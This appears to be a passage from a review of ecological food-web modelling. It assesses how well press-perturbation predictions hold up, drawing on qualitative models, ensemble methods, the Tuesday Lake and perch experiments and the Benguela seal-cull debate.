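Fisheries managers often use models that contain only the signs of the interactions between groups, and they have to decide which links to include. Tam, Lucey and colleagues (2025), in *Is there a “sweet spot” of model complexity for qualitative models*, looked for the best level of detail in a model of Canada's western Scotian Shelf and Bay of Fundy. The model had 27 groups of organisms and one fishery.

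Tam and colleagues used a quantitative model based on diets, biomasses and feeding rates as their benchmark. To allow for uncertainty in these data, they drew 40,000 sets of parameters and simulated each for 50 years. All groups survived in only 1,153 simulations, or about 3%. Most of the others collapsed within a few years, typically because a group low in the food web died out. They used the first 1,000 parameter sets in which all groups survived.

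They then built six qualitative models of the same ecosystem. Each link had a value that combined the prey's share of the predator's diet with the predator's share of the prey's mortality. The first model kept every link, and the other five dropped links with values below 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, respectively. For each model, they drew 1,000 stable sets of random interaction strengths.

The scenarios pressed phytoplankton, small open-water fish, seals and fishing effort, each both up and down. In the quantitative model, each press was a 10% change lasting 90 years, and responses under 2% counted as neutral. A group's response counted as positive or negative if more than 600 of the 1,000 runs gave that result, and as mixed if no outcome reached that majority.

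The best level of detail depended on the press. The qualitative model with all the links generally agreed poorly with the benchmark, and many of its responses were mixed. For presses on small fish and on fishing, the models that kept only links above 40% or 50% agreed best. For phytoplankton, the best thresholds were between 10% and 30%. Seals had almost no effect on other groups in the quantitative model or in any of the simplified ones, so the high agreement for presses on seals is not very informative.

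Some of the other agreement is also weak evidence of predictive skill, because the simplest models may have matched the benchmark mainly by predicting no change. With only the strongest links left, few paths connect the pressed group to the rest of the web, so most responses are neutral. Presses on small fish also left most groups neutral in the quantitative model, but there neutral meant a change too small to pass the 2% threshold. The benchmark is itself a model, so agreement with it does not show that a prediction would hold in the sea.

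Tam and colleagues suggest a 20% threshold as a general starting point because it gave the fewest neutral or mixed responses. They recommend about 10% for presses low in the food web and 40% to 50% for presses in the middle. They also advise managers to compare several models.

This advice conflicts less than it seems to with Iles and Novak's warning that leaving out weak interactions may make predictions worse, because the two studies used different information. A qualitative model draws the strength of every link from the same distribution, so a prey species that makes up 1% of a predator's diet can receive as strong a link as one that makes up 90%. Deleting the minor prey corrects this error but also removes their effects entirely. In Iles and Novak's webs, the weak links had weak values from the start, so they could remain in the model without masking the effects of the strong ones.

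## What can still be predicted without precise measurements?

Ecologists can rarely measure every interaction strength in a food web accurately, but they can often make useful predictions without doing so. They can limit their measurements to the species that matter most to a prediction, or predict how the whole community will respond instead of a single species. They can also discard models that contradict past observations and look for actions that turn out well in all the remaining models.

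### Measuring the right species first

Aufderheide and colleagues developed a way to decide which species to measure first. Their method treats a community's response to a disturbance as a sum of modes, which are fixed combinations of changes in abundance. Each mode dies away at its own rate, given by an eigenvalue of the community matrix. The predator and prey from the first section have two modes. In one, the prey are 1 unit above equilibrium and the predators 1 unit below, and these deviations shrink at a rate of 0.5. In the other, the prey are 1 unit above and the predators 0.8 units below, and the rate is 0.6. Under a press, a mode that fades slowly has more time to build up, so its contribution is inversely proportional to its rate.

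Aufderheide and colleagues compare modes to the notes of a drum. Each note makes some parts of the drum vibrate more than others, and it sounds loudest when the drummer strikes in the right place. They give each species two scores:

sensitivity of i = log(−Σₖ |vᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾| / λₖ)

influence of i = log(−Σₖ |wᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾| / λₖ)

Here λₖ is the eigenvalue of mode k. The right eigenvector v⁽ᵏ⁾ describes how strongly each species changes in that mode, and the left eigenvector w⁽ᵏ⁾ describes how strongly a press on each species excites the mode. A sensitive species tends to change a lot when others are pressed, and an influential one tends to cause large changes when it is pressed.

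Koslicki and Novak's formula for a single wrong entry implies that the worst errors are in links from sensitive species to influential ones, so these scores indicate where to measure.

The scores depend on the community matrix, which is exactly what the ecologist doesn't know yet. Aufderheide and colleagues therefore propose an iterative procedure:

1. Estimate the whole matrix roughly.
2. Calculate each species' sensitivity and influence from this estimate.
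3. Take accurate measurements of the species with the highest combined score.
4. Update the matrix and repeat.

They tested it on simulated webs of 50 species with a connectance of 0.04. Every parameter started with a typical error of 10%, and measuring a species reduced its errors to 2%. Measuring 20% of the species in this order gave predictions about as good as measuring 60% to 80% in random order. The procedure saves work because few species have high sensitivities. On average, only 15% of species had a sensitivity in the top 30% of their web's range.

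Field workers who lack even a rough matrix can start by measuring long-lived predators high in the food web, which tend to be both sensitive and influential. Predators with many kinds of prey also tend to be sensitive, though not especially influential. For all these species, the most valuable measurements are how their death rate and predation change as they become more abundant. Both contribute to self-regulation, so this agrees with Koslicki and Novak's finding that errors in self-regulation reverse many responses.

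Aufderheide and colleagues also applied their model to Gatun Lake in Panama, where the introduction of the peacock bass, a predatory fish, had changed the food web. Using rough parameters based on body size, the model correctly predicted the direction of change for nine of twelve groups of species. It was wrong about the black tern, the blackbelt cichlid, and a group of small fish that includes the sailfin molly. The tern and the small fish were among the most sensitive species in the model, so the procedure would have prioritized them for better measurement. Many of the correct predictions follow from simple reasoning, such as that the bass reduces the fish it eats, so nine out of twelve is less impressive than it sounds.

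The procedure has only been shown to work when the first estimates are good. A 10% error is far smaller than the order-of-magnitude uncertainty that Yodzis considered, and worse estimates could lead researchers to measure the wrong species first. The test also compared the overall pattern of responses, which depends mostly on the largest ones, so it can give good results even when some small responses have the wrong predicted sign.

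The scores can be misleading even when the matrix is exact, because they sum absolute values and so do not account for modes that cancel each other. In the predator–prey example, the prey has the higher sensitivity score, but the predator changes more whichever species is pressed.

### Asking about the whole community

Barabás and Allesina asked what can be learned about a whole community's stability and reactivity from a rough community matrix, A. A community is reactive if a disturbance can grow at first, even though it eventually dies away. Stability depends on the leading eigenvalue of A, the one with the largest real part. Reactivity depends on the leading eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged.

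The method assumes that an ecologist knows which links are absent and how large the strongest positive and negative effects are. The ecologist sorts all other effects into categories such as strong, medium and weak, and gives every effect in a category the same value. The method worked best when each category's value was about a quarter of the value of the category above it.

In the omnivory web of resource, consumer and predator, the strongest negative effect is −1 and the strongest positive effect is 0.4, so the negative categories are −1, −0.25 and −0.0625, and the positive ones are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.025. The predator's gain from the resource rounds to 0.1 whether it is 0.1 or 0.2, so both versions of the web become the same rough matrix. This matrix correctly predicts that both webs are stable. It also predicts that extra resource will increase the consumer, which is right for the first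 web but wrong for the second.

Barabás and Allesina tested the method on random matrices of 50 to 500 species, and placed a tenth of the effects in a neighbouring category to imitate human error. In 90% of cases, the error in the leading eigenvalue was below 16% of the total spread of the eigenvalues. Even when the leading eigenvalue's distance from zero was less than 5% of the spread, the rough matrix predicted stability correctly 90% of the time. The error varied more for nine food webs based on field data, from 3% to 151% of the spread.

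Rough estimates are good enough here because nobody has to invert the matrix, the step that magnifies small errors in eigenvalues near zero. The eigenvalues of a large matrix can also be insensitive to the details of its entries. If the entries are random with an average of zero, the eigenvalues fill a circle with radius

√(SV)

where S is the number of species and V is the variance of the entries. Rounding the entries affects the radius only if it changes the variance. For example, entries spread evenly between −1 and 1 have a variance of 1/3. Rounding each to −1, 0 or 1 raises the variance to 1/2, which makes the circle 22% too wide. If −0.5 and 0.5 are also allowed, the circle is only 6% too wide. The direction of a single response, by contrast, depends on a few specific products of interaction strengths, and rounding can change which of them is larger.

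The method can fail if the matrix is far from normal, because small changes to the entries of such a matrix can move its eigenvalues a long way. It can also fail if a few interactions are much stronger than the rest, because most of the others are then rounded to zero. Barabás and Allesina recommend concentrating on the strongest interactions in such webs. The complex webs that Iles and Novak simulated had similarly skewed interaction strengths, and measuring the strongest interactions improved predictions.

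Rough estimates also can't show whether all the species can coexist at positive abundances. In a Lotka–Volterra model, calculating the equilibrium abundances requires inverting the matrix of per-capita effects, so the results can be sensitive to measurement errors, just as predicted press responses are. Many management decisions also depend on information that a stability analysis doesn't provide. For example, a manager who knows that a lake will recover from a small disturbance still doesn't know whether stocking it with one fish species will reduce another.

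The overall change caused by a press is not necessarily easier to predict than the change in each species, because errors in the species predictions can make the predicted overall change too small (Thebault 2020, *Why scaling up uncertain predictions to higher levels of organisation will underestimate change*). Suppose a model predicts that each of 100 species will change by 1 unit, with independent errors that are typically 1 unit and average to zero. The predicted distance between the old and new communities, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, is 10. The actual distance will be about 14, because the squared errors add up. Errors would partly cancel in a simple sum such as total biomass, so the size of the underestimate depends on how community change is measured.

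### Discarding models that contradict observations

Conservationists applied a press perturbation to Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, through a programme to eradicate feral cats that ran from 1985 to 2000. Rabbit numbers then exploded and caused widespread damage, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island*. The next project aimed to remove rabbits, rats and mice, although many of the interactions between the island's species were still poorly known.

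Raymond, McInnes and colleagues (2011), in *Qualitative modelling of invasive species eradication on subantarctic Macquarie Island*, therefore combined the predictions of a large number of possible models. Melbourne-Thomas, Constable and colleagues (2013), in *Testing Paradigms of Ecosystem Change under Climate Warming in Antarctica*, describe how this kind of simulation works:

1. Draw a signed graph of the ecosystem and mark the links that may not exist.
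2. Include or omit each uncertain link, and draw a random strength for every link in the model.
3. Discard the model if it is unstable.
4. If a past response to a known press is available, discard the model if it does not reproduce that response.
5. Repeat this many times, then count how many of the remaining models predict an increase, a decrease or no change in each species.

An observation can improve predictions about other species because different responses depend on some of the same interaction strengths. In the omnivory web, suppose all strengths are drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Before unstable webs are discarded, the direct benefit of extra resource to the consumer outweighs the harm through extra predators in 50% of the draws. If ecologists once added predators and saw the resource increase, strong predation on consumers becomes more likely, so a larger share of the draws consistent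 with that observation have it. Among these draws, the benefit outweighs the harm in only 42%. The direction of the consumer's response remains uncertain because the two responses share only one strength that affects their direction.

The models of Macquarie Island produced several consistent predictions. Removing only one or two of the three pests generally left the native species under continued pressure, which strongly supported removing all three together. With all three gone, the models predicted that tall tussock vegetation and nesting seabirds would recover. They also showed a risk that the mouse eradication would fail, partly because of the position of mice in the food web, and that two non-native birds, redpolls and starlings, would multiply. ACAP's *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* (2011), a news item from the international agreement on albatrosses and petrels,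 reported that no rodents had been seen since the baiting. This was encouraging, but it was too early to show that the mice were gone.

This filter is only as reliable as the observation it uses. For example, one could require every model of Macquarie Island to predict more rabbits after cats are removed. But ecologists disagreed about whether the loss of cats was the only cause of the rabbit increase. If other causes contributed, the filter might discard good models and keep bad ones.

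Sometimes no suitable observation is available for selecting models. Melbourne-Thomas and colleagues studied the western Antarctic Peninsula, where researchers had reported declines in Adélie and chinstrap penguins. They wanted to test an explanation of these declines, so they couldn't also use them to select their models, and nobody had documented another informative response. They compared a simple model with an extended one that contained more of the plankton. The presses were regional warming and increased krill fishing.

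| Group | Share of simple models with a decrease | Share of extended models with a decrease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adélie penguins | 90% | 92% |
| Chinstrap penguins | 26% | 55% |
| Krill | 87% | 62% |

Both models support a decline in Adélie penguins. For chinstraps, 74% of the simple model's simulations predicted an increase. This passes the 70% threshold that Melbourne-Thomas and colleagues used for clear support, but it contradicts the reported decline. The prediction depended heavily on the direct effects of sea ice on penguins. When the researchers removed these effects for both species, 84% of simulations predicted a decrease in chinstraps.

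### When is agreement among models a probability?

If 80% of the remaining models predict an increase, the probability of an increase can be taken as 80% only when the distribution of interaction strengths reflects how likely each value is. Modellers often draw every strength from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 only because they have no better information.

In the omnivory web, this choice strongly affects the result. With all strengths drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the direct benefit to the consumer outweighs the harm through the predator in 50% of the draws. This share rises to 66% if the predator's gain from the resource is instead drawn between 0 and 0.5, and to 89% if the upper limit is 0.1. All three cases have the same interaction signs and differ only in the range the modeller assumed for that one link.

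Uncertain links raise the same problem. Simulating a web equally often with and without a link assumes a 50% chance that the link exists, even if the biologists who drew it think it probably does. Taking more samples does not help. A million samples would measure the share very accurately, but it would still describe the chosen distribution and not the ecosystem.

Bayesian inference can provide a better justified distribution of interaction strengths by starting with a distribution of plausible values and giving more weight to those that fit the data well. The weighted share of models that predict an increase is then the probability of an increase, provided that the model's equations and the starting distribution are reasonable. *Bayesian characterization of uncertainty in species interaction strengths* (2015) notes that field research has focused on single best estimates and significance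 tests, which do not provide the distributions needed for such calculations. When data are scarce, the result depends strongly on the starting distribution.

Another option is to avoid probabilities altogether. In *Predicting the ecosystem-wide impacts of eradication with limited information*, Han, Kristensen and colleagues (2020) used both approaches to predict the effects of controlling feral cats and black rats on Christmas Island. The percentages of models predicting each outcome were ambiguous and of little practical use. A Boolean analysis, which summarises the models' predictions as logical rules, was more informative. It suggested that controlling only cats was risky for native species, and that also controlling rats reduced the risk. Han and colleagues therefore recommend prioritising rat control in the habitats of the most valued native species that might be harmed.

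The share of models that predict an increase can be useful even if it isn't a probability. If nearly all models predict an increase under several different distributions and versions of the web, the prediction doesn't depend much on the modeller's assumptions. The 90% and 92% for Adélie penguins are some evidence that their predicted response is robust in this way, while the 26% and 55% for chinstraps show that their predicted response depends on the choice of model.

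### Choosing actions that work in many models

Some management actions may have the desired effect whatever the interaction strengths. Suppose a manager wants more of the consumer in the omnivory web. Feeding the resource may increase or reduce the consumer, but removing predators increases it in every stable version of the web, because the consumer then faces less predation and has more food. Per unit of sustained removal, the consumer increases by 2.64 if the predator's gain from the resource is 0.1 and by 3.18 if it is 0.2. The manager can choose between these two actions without measuring interaction strengths, as long as the signs of the interactions are right and the removal is small enough for the predator to survive.

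Few choices are this clear in larger webs, so modellers compare actions across an ensemble, a large set of models considered plausible. The standard form of ensemble ecosystem modelling draws parameters at random and keeps the models in which all species coexist at a stable equilibrium. Conservation researchers have used it to assess reintroducing species and controlling invasive ones. Suitable models can be extremely rare. *Unlocking ensemble ecosystem modelling for large and complex networks* (2023) cites a 15-species ecosystem for which fewer than one in a million random draws passed. The paper presents a faster method that produces equivalent ensembles by gradually moving its draws towards parameter values that meet the requirements.

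A fast method can still use the wrong requirements. Vollert, Drovandi and Adams (2024), in *Ecosystem knowledge should replace coexistence and stability assumptions in ecological network modelling*, point out that nobody can directly observe a stable equilibrium, and a population that looks steady may be changing slowly. They propose using expert knowledge of past abundances instead. Experts may know, for example, that a national park had between 200 and 600 dingoes over the past ten years, or that a population never doubled or halved within a month. The modeller then keeps only the models that stay within such limits over the observed period, and these need not have a stable equilibrium.

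Vollert and colleagues compared four sets of requirements for selecting the models in an ensemble, from the standard set to limits on both abundance and its rate of change. The choice of requirements strongly affected the predicted populations, their responses to management and the resulting decisions. Agreement among the models in an ensemble therefore depends on how they were selected as well as on how their parameters were drawn. An advantage of the new requirements is that field workers can check them against their own experience.

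Modellers can also combine models with different structures. *Fish should not be in isolation* (2020) used an ensemble to calculate sustainable fishing levels for the North Sea, so that these levels would not depend on a single model's structure.

Even an ensemble whose forecasts vary widely can improve a decision. A manager needs to know the difference between the outcomes of acting and doing nothing, and errors that affect both forecasts equally cancel out of that difference. Adams, Sisson and colleagues (2020), in *Informing management decisions for ecological networks*, tested this idea on 1,000 simulated ecosystems of two to nine species. They simulated 20 years of monitoring, with surveys every one, two or four years and measurement errors of 10% to 40%, plus a best case of yearly surveys with 1% errors. They then fitted models to these data with Bayesian inference and predicted how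 eradicating a predator would affect the other species ten years later.

The models predicted the direction of the effect correctly more than 70% of the time, which can be enough to change a decision. With a 70% chance of benefit and a 30% chance of harm, acting does more good than harm on average if the possible harm is less than 2.3 times the possible benefit. With even odds, the possible harm would have to be smaller than the possible benefit. Adams and colleagues also found that more accurate and more frequent monitoring could improve the predictions.

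The test conditions favoured the models, though. Adams and colleagues assumed that the modeller knew which species interacted, and they fitted the same equations that had generated the data. The only random fluctuations in the simulated population data came from measurement error.

Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, criticised tests on simulated data for this reason and used real populations instead. Their data came from 110 laboratory microcosms, each with three to five species of single-celled aquatic organisms, counted daily for 19 days. For each microcosm, they found 500 Lotka–Volterra models that fitted the counts about equally well. They then simulated harvesting each species for three more days, and called a prediction ambiguous if fewer than 85% of the models gave the same direction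 of change. They found that 91% of the simulated presses had ambiguous results, although the models generally predicted that the harvested species itself would decline.

Lubiana Botelho and colleagues also tested accuracy by fitting models to the first 18 days and forecasting the abundances on day 19. Even among the 50 best models for each microcosm, none came within 25% of the true abundance for all species at once. The 91% figure measures only agreement between models, because nobody harvested the real microcosms. The 85% threshold is strict for a manager who would benefit from odds of 70%, and a three-day simulation reveals little about the new equilibrium.

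The most important difference between the two studies may be what the modellers knew about the interactions. Lubiana Botelho and colleagues inferred from the data whether two species were competitors, mutualists, or predator and prey, and the type was clearly consistent across their 500 models for fewer than 1% of interactions. In many food webs, ecologists already know who eats whom from gut contents or direct observation, and could exclude most of these contradictory models before fitting any data.

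## How have predictions fared in field experiments and management disputes?

Ecologists use interaction matrices far more often than they measure them. In *Interaction Matrices as Unifying Tools for Navigating Ecological Complexity*, Terry, Tabi and colleagues found that 35 of the 210 articles published in the journal *Ecology Letters* in 2023 used one in some way. The interaction strengths in many such matrices come from theory or body size. In *Community Interaction Webs and Zooplankton Responses to Planktivory Manipulations*, Ives, Carpenter and Dennis (1999) cite only three studies of laboratory communities and four of field communities in which researchers manipulated species independently and measured how the others changed, though the list may not be complete.

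This is partly because the work is laborious. Pressing each of nine species in turn, with four enclosures per press and four controls, requires 40 enclosures. The results are net effects, so the ecologist must then invert them to obtain the direct effects, which magnifies any errors. Nobody can run such an experiment on whole lakes, and Ives and colleagues warn that interactions in enclosures are often poor predictors of those in whole lakes.

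### Replicates that respond in opposite directions

*Press perturbations and the predictability of ecological interactions in a food web* (Schmitz 1997) is one of the few papers that directly compare predicted responses with observed ones. Schmitz based his predictions on a community matrix he estimated for an old field (abandoned farmland). Attayde and Hansson draw on his paper to warn that a species can respond in the opposite direction from the one expected in any one replicate, so the average across replicates can be close to zero even if the press has strong effects.

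The omnivory web of resource, consumer and predator shows how this happens. Suppose an experimenter feeds the resource in eight ponds, and the predator's gain from the resource is 0.1 in half of them and 0.2 in the rest. The consumer increases by 0.11 in four ponds and decreases by 0.09 in the other four. The average change is 0.01, a tenth of the size of the change in a typical pond, and a standard test would find no effect. Comparing the spread in fed and unfed ponds could reveal the effect, because the consumer's abundance would vary more among the fed ponds.

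Schmitz suggested that ecologists state their hypotheses as probabilities of change instead of fixed directions. Such hypotheses are more realistic but harder to refute. With four replicates, for example, it is hard to distinguish a 70% chance that a species increases from a 50% chance, which predicts no direction. The species would increase in exactly two of the four replicates 26% of the time in the first case and 38% of the time in the second.

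Attayde and Hansson grouped the plankton in their perch experiment at three levels of detail and calculated how many of the fish's effects had no clear direction, using 90% probability as their criterion.

| Level of detail | No clear direction after 14 days | No clear direction after 28 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total phytoplankton and total zooplankton (2) | 50% | 0% |
| Broad groups, such as green algae or rotifers (8) | 75% | 62% |
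| Mostly single genera (21) | 90% | 76% |

Results were clearer for coarser groups, as in Yodzis's 1988 calculations, but some plankton responded in the opposite direction to their group's total.

Every effect with a clear direction was positive, even though perch of this size eat zooplankton. After 28 days, there was a 99% probability that total zooplankton had grown faster with fish than without. Fish waste may have fertilised the algae, which then fed more zooplankton. The result supports Yodzis's doubt that adding predators must reduce their prey.

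The evidence at genus level is weak, however. The 90% criterion roughly requires at least 15 of the 16 pairings of a fish enclosure with a control to agree on the direction of the effect. If fish had no effect, about 6% of taxa, or about one of the 21, would meet this criterion by chance. After 14 days, only two had a clear direction. The high share of unclear effects may therefore reflect the small number of enclosures as much as real differences between them. More enclosures would reduce the uncertainty about the average effect, but not the variation among enclosures.

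### Four weeks or several years

In the perch experiment, lengthening the press from 14 to 28 days cut the share of effects on zooplankton with no clear direction from 90% to 40%, but the share for phytoplankton stayed at 81%. Attayde and Hansson point out that 14 days may span ten generations of algae, so the experiment probably missed their short-term responses. They suggest that communities may behave erratically before they approach a new equilibrium. A simpler explanation for the zooplankton result is that real differences in growth had more time to build up relative to sampling errors.

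The estimated probability that fish benefited the alga *Pandorina* was 100% after 14 days but 37% after 28 days. With 21 taxa, one early result like this could be due to chance, but an ecologist who had stopped after two weeks could not have checked.

Ives and colleagues had a much longer record, from Tuesday Lake in Michigan. In early summer 1985, experimenters removed about 90% of the lake's minnows, which eat zooplankton, and added a similar mass of bass, which eat minnows. After the summer of 1986 they reversed the change, and by 1987 the minnows had returned to their earlier level. Zooplankton species responded differently, and some became more abundant when there were more fish to eat them.

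To explain this, Ives and colleagues estimated the direct effects from changes between weekly samples and used them to calculate the long-term response. Leaving out some terms for the season and the food supply, their equation was

xᵢ(t + 1) − xᵢ(t) = cᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + aᵢ u(t)

Here xᵢ is the logarithm of the biomass of group i, u is the logarithm of the rate at which fish eat zooplankton, and cᵢ is a constant. The coefficients bᵢⱼ are the direct effects between groups, and aᵢ is the direct effect of fish predation. At equilibrium the left side is zero, so a lasting change in u shifts the community by

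dx/du = −B⁻¹a

This is the press formula, applied to a press that affects several species at once.

Two of the nine groups can be worked out by hand. In the best-fitting model, the large water flea *Daphnia pulex* and a group of omnivorous copepods (small crustaceans) affected each other, but none of the other groups affected either of them. If p and o are their responses to one unit of u, then

−0.59p − 0.40o − 0.26 = 0

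−0.06p − 0.14o = 0

The solution is p = −0.62 and o = +0.27, and the observed responses between years with different levels of fish predation were −0.59 and +0.26. A doubling of fish predation was associated with about a third less *D. pulex*. The copepods increased because they had lost a competitor.

The small water flea *Bosmina* shows the difference between short-term and long-term effects even more clearly. The best-fitting model contains no direct effect of fish on *Bosmina*, yet *Bosmina* biomass rose by 73% for each doubling of fish predation. According to the coefficients, a little more than half of this rise came from the decline of *D. pulex*, and the rest from a decline in phantom midges, whose larvae eat *Bosmina*.

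The rise would also have been slow. *Bosmina*'s self-regulation was only 0.07 per week, so each week it would have covered about 7% of the remaining distance to its new equilibrium. Even if all the other species had changed at once, *Bosmina* would have completed only a quarter of its response in the four weeks of the perch experiment.

### How good was the fit in Tuesday Lake?

The correlation between calculated and observed long-term responses was 0.96 across eight of the groups. This excludes the midges, because the model did not include effects of other zooplankton on them. When Ives and colleagues removed the direct effect of fish on *D. pulex* from the calculation, the correlation dropped to 0.71. Removing the direct effect of fish on the midges or on another large water flea hardly changed the correlation. *D. pulex* therefore seems to have transmitted much of the disturbance to the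 rest of the community.

Both sets of numbers behind the 0.96 came from the same seven years, so, as Ives and colleagues say, it does not test prediction. A test would have fitted the model to some years and predicted the others. The model also explained only 5% to 30% of the variation in week-to-week changes, depending on the group. To limit the number of possible models, the researchers had fixed most of the signs in advance, for example by not allowing fish to benefit any zooplankton directly.

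They also fitted the equations with a second method, which treats all unexplained variation as measurement error. The original method treats it all as real fluctuation in the populations, when it is actually a mixture of both. The two methods gave similar coefficients and population curves, but the second predicted the long-term responses poorly, with values far too low for the water flea *Daphnia rosea* and for carnivorous copepods. This is the same problem with inversion described in earlier sections, here found in field data. Self-regulation in *D. rosea* was one of the coefficients that differed most between the methods, and the equilibrium calculation divides all the other effects on the species by it.

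Ives and colleagues used the original coefficients for the rest of their analysis because they predicted the long-term changes better. That is reasonable for explaining what happened in the lake, but to make a forecast, they would have had to choose between the two methods before seeing the outcome.

Hulot and colleagues (2000), in *Functional diversity governs ecosystem response to nutrient enrichment*, compared models with an experiment in which they added nutrients to enclosed parts of a lake. A model that divided each level of the food web into groups by size and diet predicted the results, but models with a single food chain did not.

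The failure of the food-chain models matters because their structure alone determines the direction of every response. In a lake, grazers may eat small algae but not large ones. Extra nutrients can then benefit mainly the large algae, while grazers limit the small ones. A model that treats all algae as one group can't represent this, however accurate its interaction strengths are. A model with more groups also has more ways to match a result, so the detailed model's success would be more convincing if it were repeated in other lakes.

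### Would culling seals increase the hake catch?

The Benguela Current off southern Africa supports a large hake fishery and about 1.5 to 2 million fur seals, which also eat hake. The argument for culling the seals is that fewer seals should leave more hake for the boats.

Wickens (1989), in *Interactions of the South African fur seal and fisheries in the Benguela*, simulated less predation by seals and obtained a larger hake yield, as the argument predicts. But she warned that too little was known about hake populations, and that interactions between species could turn the increase into a decrease. She also found that conflicts at sea were a real problem and influenced fishermen's view of seals as competitors. Seals take fish from nets and lines, disturb fishing and damage gear. Fishermen who see this every day have good reason to dislike seals, but what they see is weak evidence of how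 many hake there would be without seals.

Large hake also eat smaller hake of both species found in these waters, shallow-water hake and deep-water hake. About 12% of the 7,692 hake stomachs with food in them, collected between 1999 and 2013, contained other hake. If seals eat hake that would otherwise eat other hake, a cull has two opposing effects on the catch, because it saves some hake from seals but leaves more hake to eat other hake.

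The omnivory web can illustrate this conflict, although its interaction strengths are not estimates for the Benguela. The predator represents the seals, the consumer the shallow-water hake, and the resource the deep-water hake. If the seals' gain from deep-water hake is 0.1, each unit of sustained culling raises shallow-water hake by 2.64 and lowers deep-water hake by 1.70. The total amount of hake increases by 0.94, but the value of the stock falls if a unit of deep-water hake is worth more than 1.56 times as much to the fishery as a unit of shallow-water hake.

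In the early 1990s, the fisheries scientists André Punt and Doug Butterworth and their colleagues modelled the two hake species, other predatory fish and seals. The modellers wanted to know how seals eating hake, and a possible seal cull, would affect sustainable catches and catch rates, according to *Incorporating cannibalism and inter-species predation effects into the hake assessment model* (Ross-Gillespie and Butterworth, 2013).

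In 1998, Yodzis published an analysis of a much larger food web. He varied the uncertain interaction strengths and examined the distribution of changes in the total yield of the main commercial fish. He concluded that a cull was more likely to reduce this yield than to increase it. This does not directly contradict a model in which the hake catch rises, because a gain in hake can coincide with a larger loss in other fish. In *Must top predators be culled for the sake of fisheries?* (2001), he attributed some of the controversy to the social and economic stakes. He also saw the attention and new data as a rare chance to test ecological theory on a large, complex system.

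*A critical look at the potential of Ecopath with Ecosim* (Plagányi and Butterworth, 2004) reviews a widely used software package for large food-web models and sets out many of the reasons fisheries modellers had to distrust such models. Several of its points also apply to Yodzis's analysis. Each added species brings poorly known feeding relationships and parameters that have not been measured accurately. Users of complex models had often ignored these uncertainties, whereas scientists who set catch limits with single-species models routinely check how uncertainty affects their advice.

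That last criticism applies less to Yodzis, whose analysis centred on uncertainty. Plagányi and Butterworth themselves suggest that ecosystem models would be more useful if they gave probability distributions for a range of likely responses. The main disagreement is over how much of the web to include. A small model is easier to fit to data but is reliable only if the omitted paths don't matter. Including those paths means relying on rough estimates of their strengths, which can also lead to wrong predictions.

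### What have researchers learnt since?

Later studies of the Benguela have weakened the simple argument for a cull but have not settled the direction of its effect. *Diet of the Cape fur seal Arctocephalus pusillus pusillus*, which covers one site at Plettenberg Bay between 2003 and 2008, ranks shallow-water hake fifth among the seals' main prey by number, behind anchovy, sardine, horse mackerel and a small flatfish. The seals ate more sardine per year than the local purse-seine boats caught, so they may have competed more with the sardine fishery there than with the hake fishery. Diets can differ elsewhere on the coast, and even at this site the share of anchovy rose and that of sardine fell within six years.

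Shannon, Christensen and Walters fitted an ecosystem model of the southern Benguela to data from 1978 to 2002 and estimated that fishing patterns explained only 2% to 3% of the variability. If fishing explained so little, an effect of seals on the catch would be hard to detect in the same data.

A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to detect a cull's effect on hake catches. Suppose that catches vary by 30% from year to year and that a cull raises the average by 5%. If scientists compare ten years before the cull with ten years after it, the difference has a standard error of about 13%, far larger than the effect. For the effect to be twice its standard error, they would need nearly 300 years of data both before and after the cull. A cull also has to be large for scientists to learn anything about hake from it. Between 1993 and 2001, conservation staff killed 153 seals that were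 preying on young gannets, or about one seal in 10,000.

Ross-Gillespie and Butterworth returned to the hake model with better data in 2013. They modeled only the two hake species at first, leaving seals for later. Even then, many versions of the model oscillated or drove populations extinct. They obtained reasonable fits only after reducing predation with two scaling factors, each set to 0.7, where 1 means full strength. In these fits, both hake species were less depleted than in the standard assessment. Almost twenty years after the original model, predation among hake was still difficult to model even without seals, and any prediction about seals depends on it.

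### Which problems would better measurements solve?

Measuring interaction strengths precisely would help most when biologists know which species interact and the press is small. The alternative fit for Tuesday Lake, for example, had a plausible structure but failed, probably because some of its strengths were wrong. Measurement also helps when replicates differ, but only if biologists measure each pond or lake separately.

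The manager also needs to know how the press directly affects each species. When Ives and colleagues used only the interactions among zooplankton, they could not predict which species would respond most strongly. They had to add the direct effects of fish on every species. For a seal cull, this means knowing what the seals eat as well as how their prey interact.

Measuring interaction strengths more precisely does not make up for missing links in a web. Suppose a biologist studies the omnivory web with a gain of 0.2 but overlooks that the predator eats the resource. The web then looks like a straight chain, in which feeding the resource is certain to increase the consumer, in this case by 0.32. In the actual web, the consumer declines by 0.09. The biologist could measure the other seven entries perfectly and still predict the wrong direction. Watching what the predator eats for longer would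 solve this particular problem.

Other missing links never show up in gut contents. Berlow and colleagues point out that food-web research has largely ignored competition, disturbance and species that improve conditions for others. Gut contents also miss the effects of fear. Beckerman, Uriarte and Schmitz (1997), in *Experimental evidence for a behavior-mediated trophic cascade in a terrestrial food chain*, tested whether predators in old fields affect plants by reducing the number of herbivores or by changing their behaviour, and found evidence for behaviour. If frightened herbivores eat less, predators help plants even when they kill few herbivores. For small changes, the community matrix can include this as a direct positive effect of predators on plants, but only if researchers think to look for it.

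Large presses create a different problem, because even exact slopes at the old equilibrium don't show how the curve bends further away. Plagányi and Butterworth describe a model of the Gulf of Thailand that used conditions in 1963, before heavy fishing, to reproduce the ecosystem of 1980. Many of the calculated changes agreed reasonably well with surveys, but for crabs and lobsters the model gave a change of more than 1,000-fold, compared with an observed threefold change. Plagányi and Butterworth add that a model can fit such data well even if it gets the causes wrong.

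To predict the effect of a large press, field workers have to measure interactions over the whole range of abundances the press will produce, which requires far more data than measuring slopes. In Tuesday Lake, Ives and colleagues checked 594 possible departures from their straight-line model. They could think of no biological explanation for the strongest one, and it accounted for little of the remaining variation. With that many comparisons, some will look strong by chance, so real curvature has to be very pronounced to stand out.

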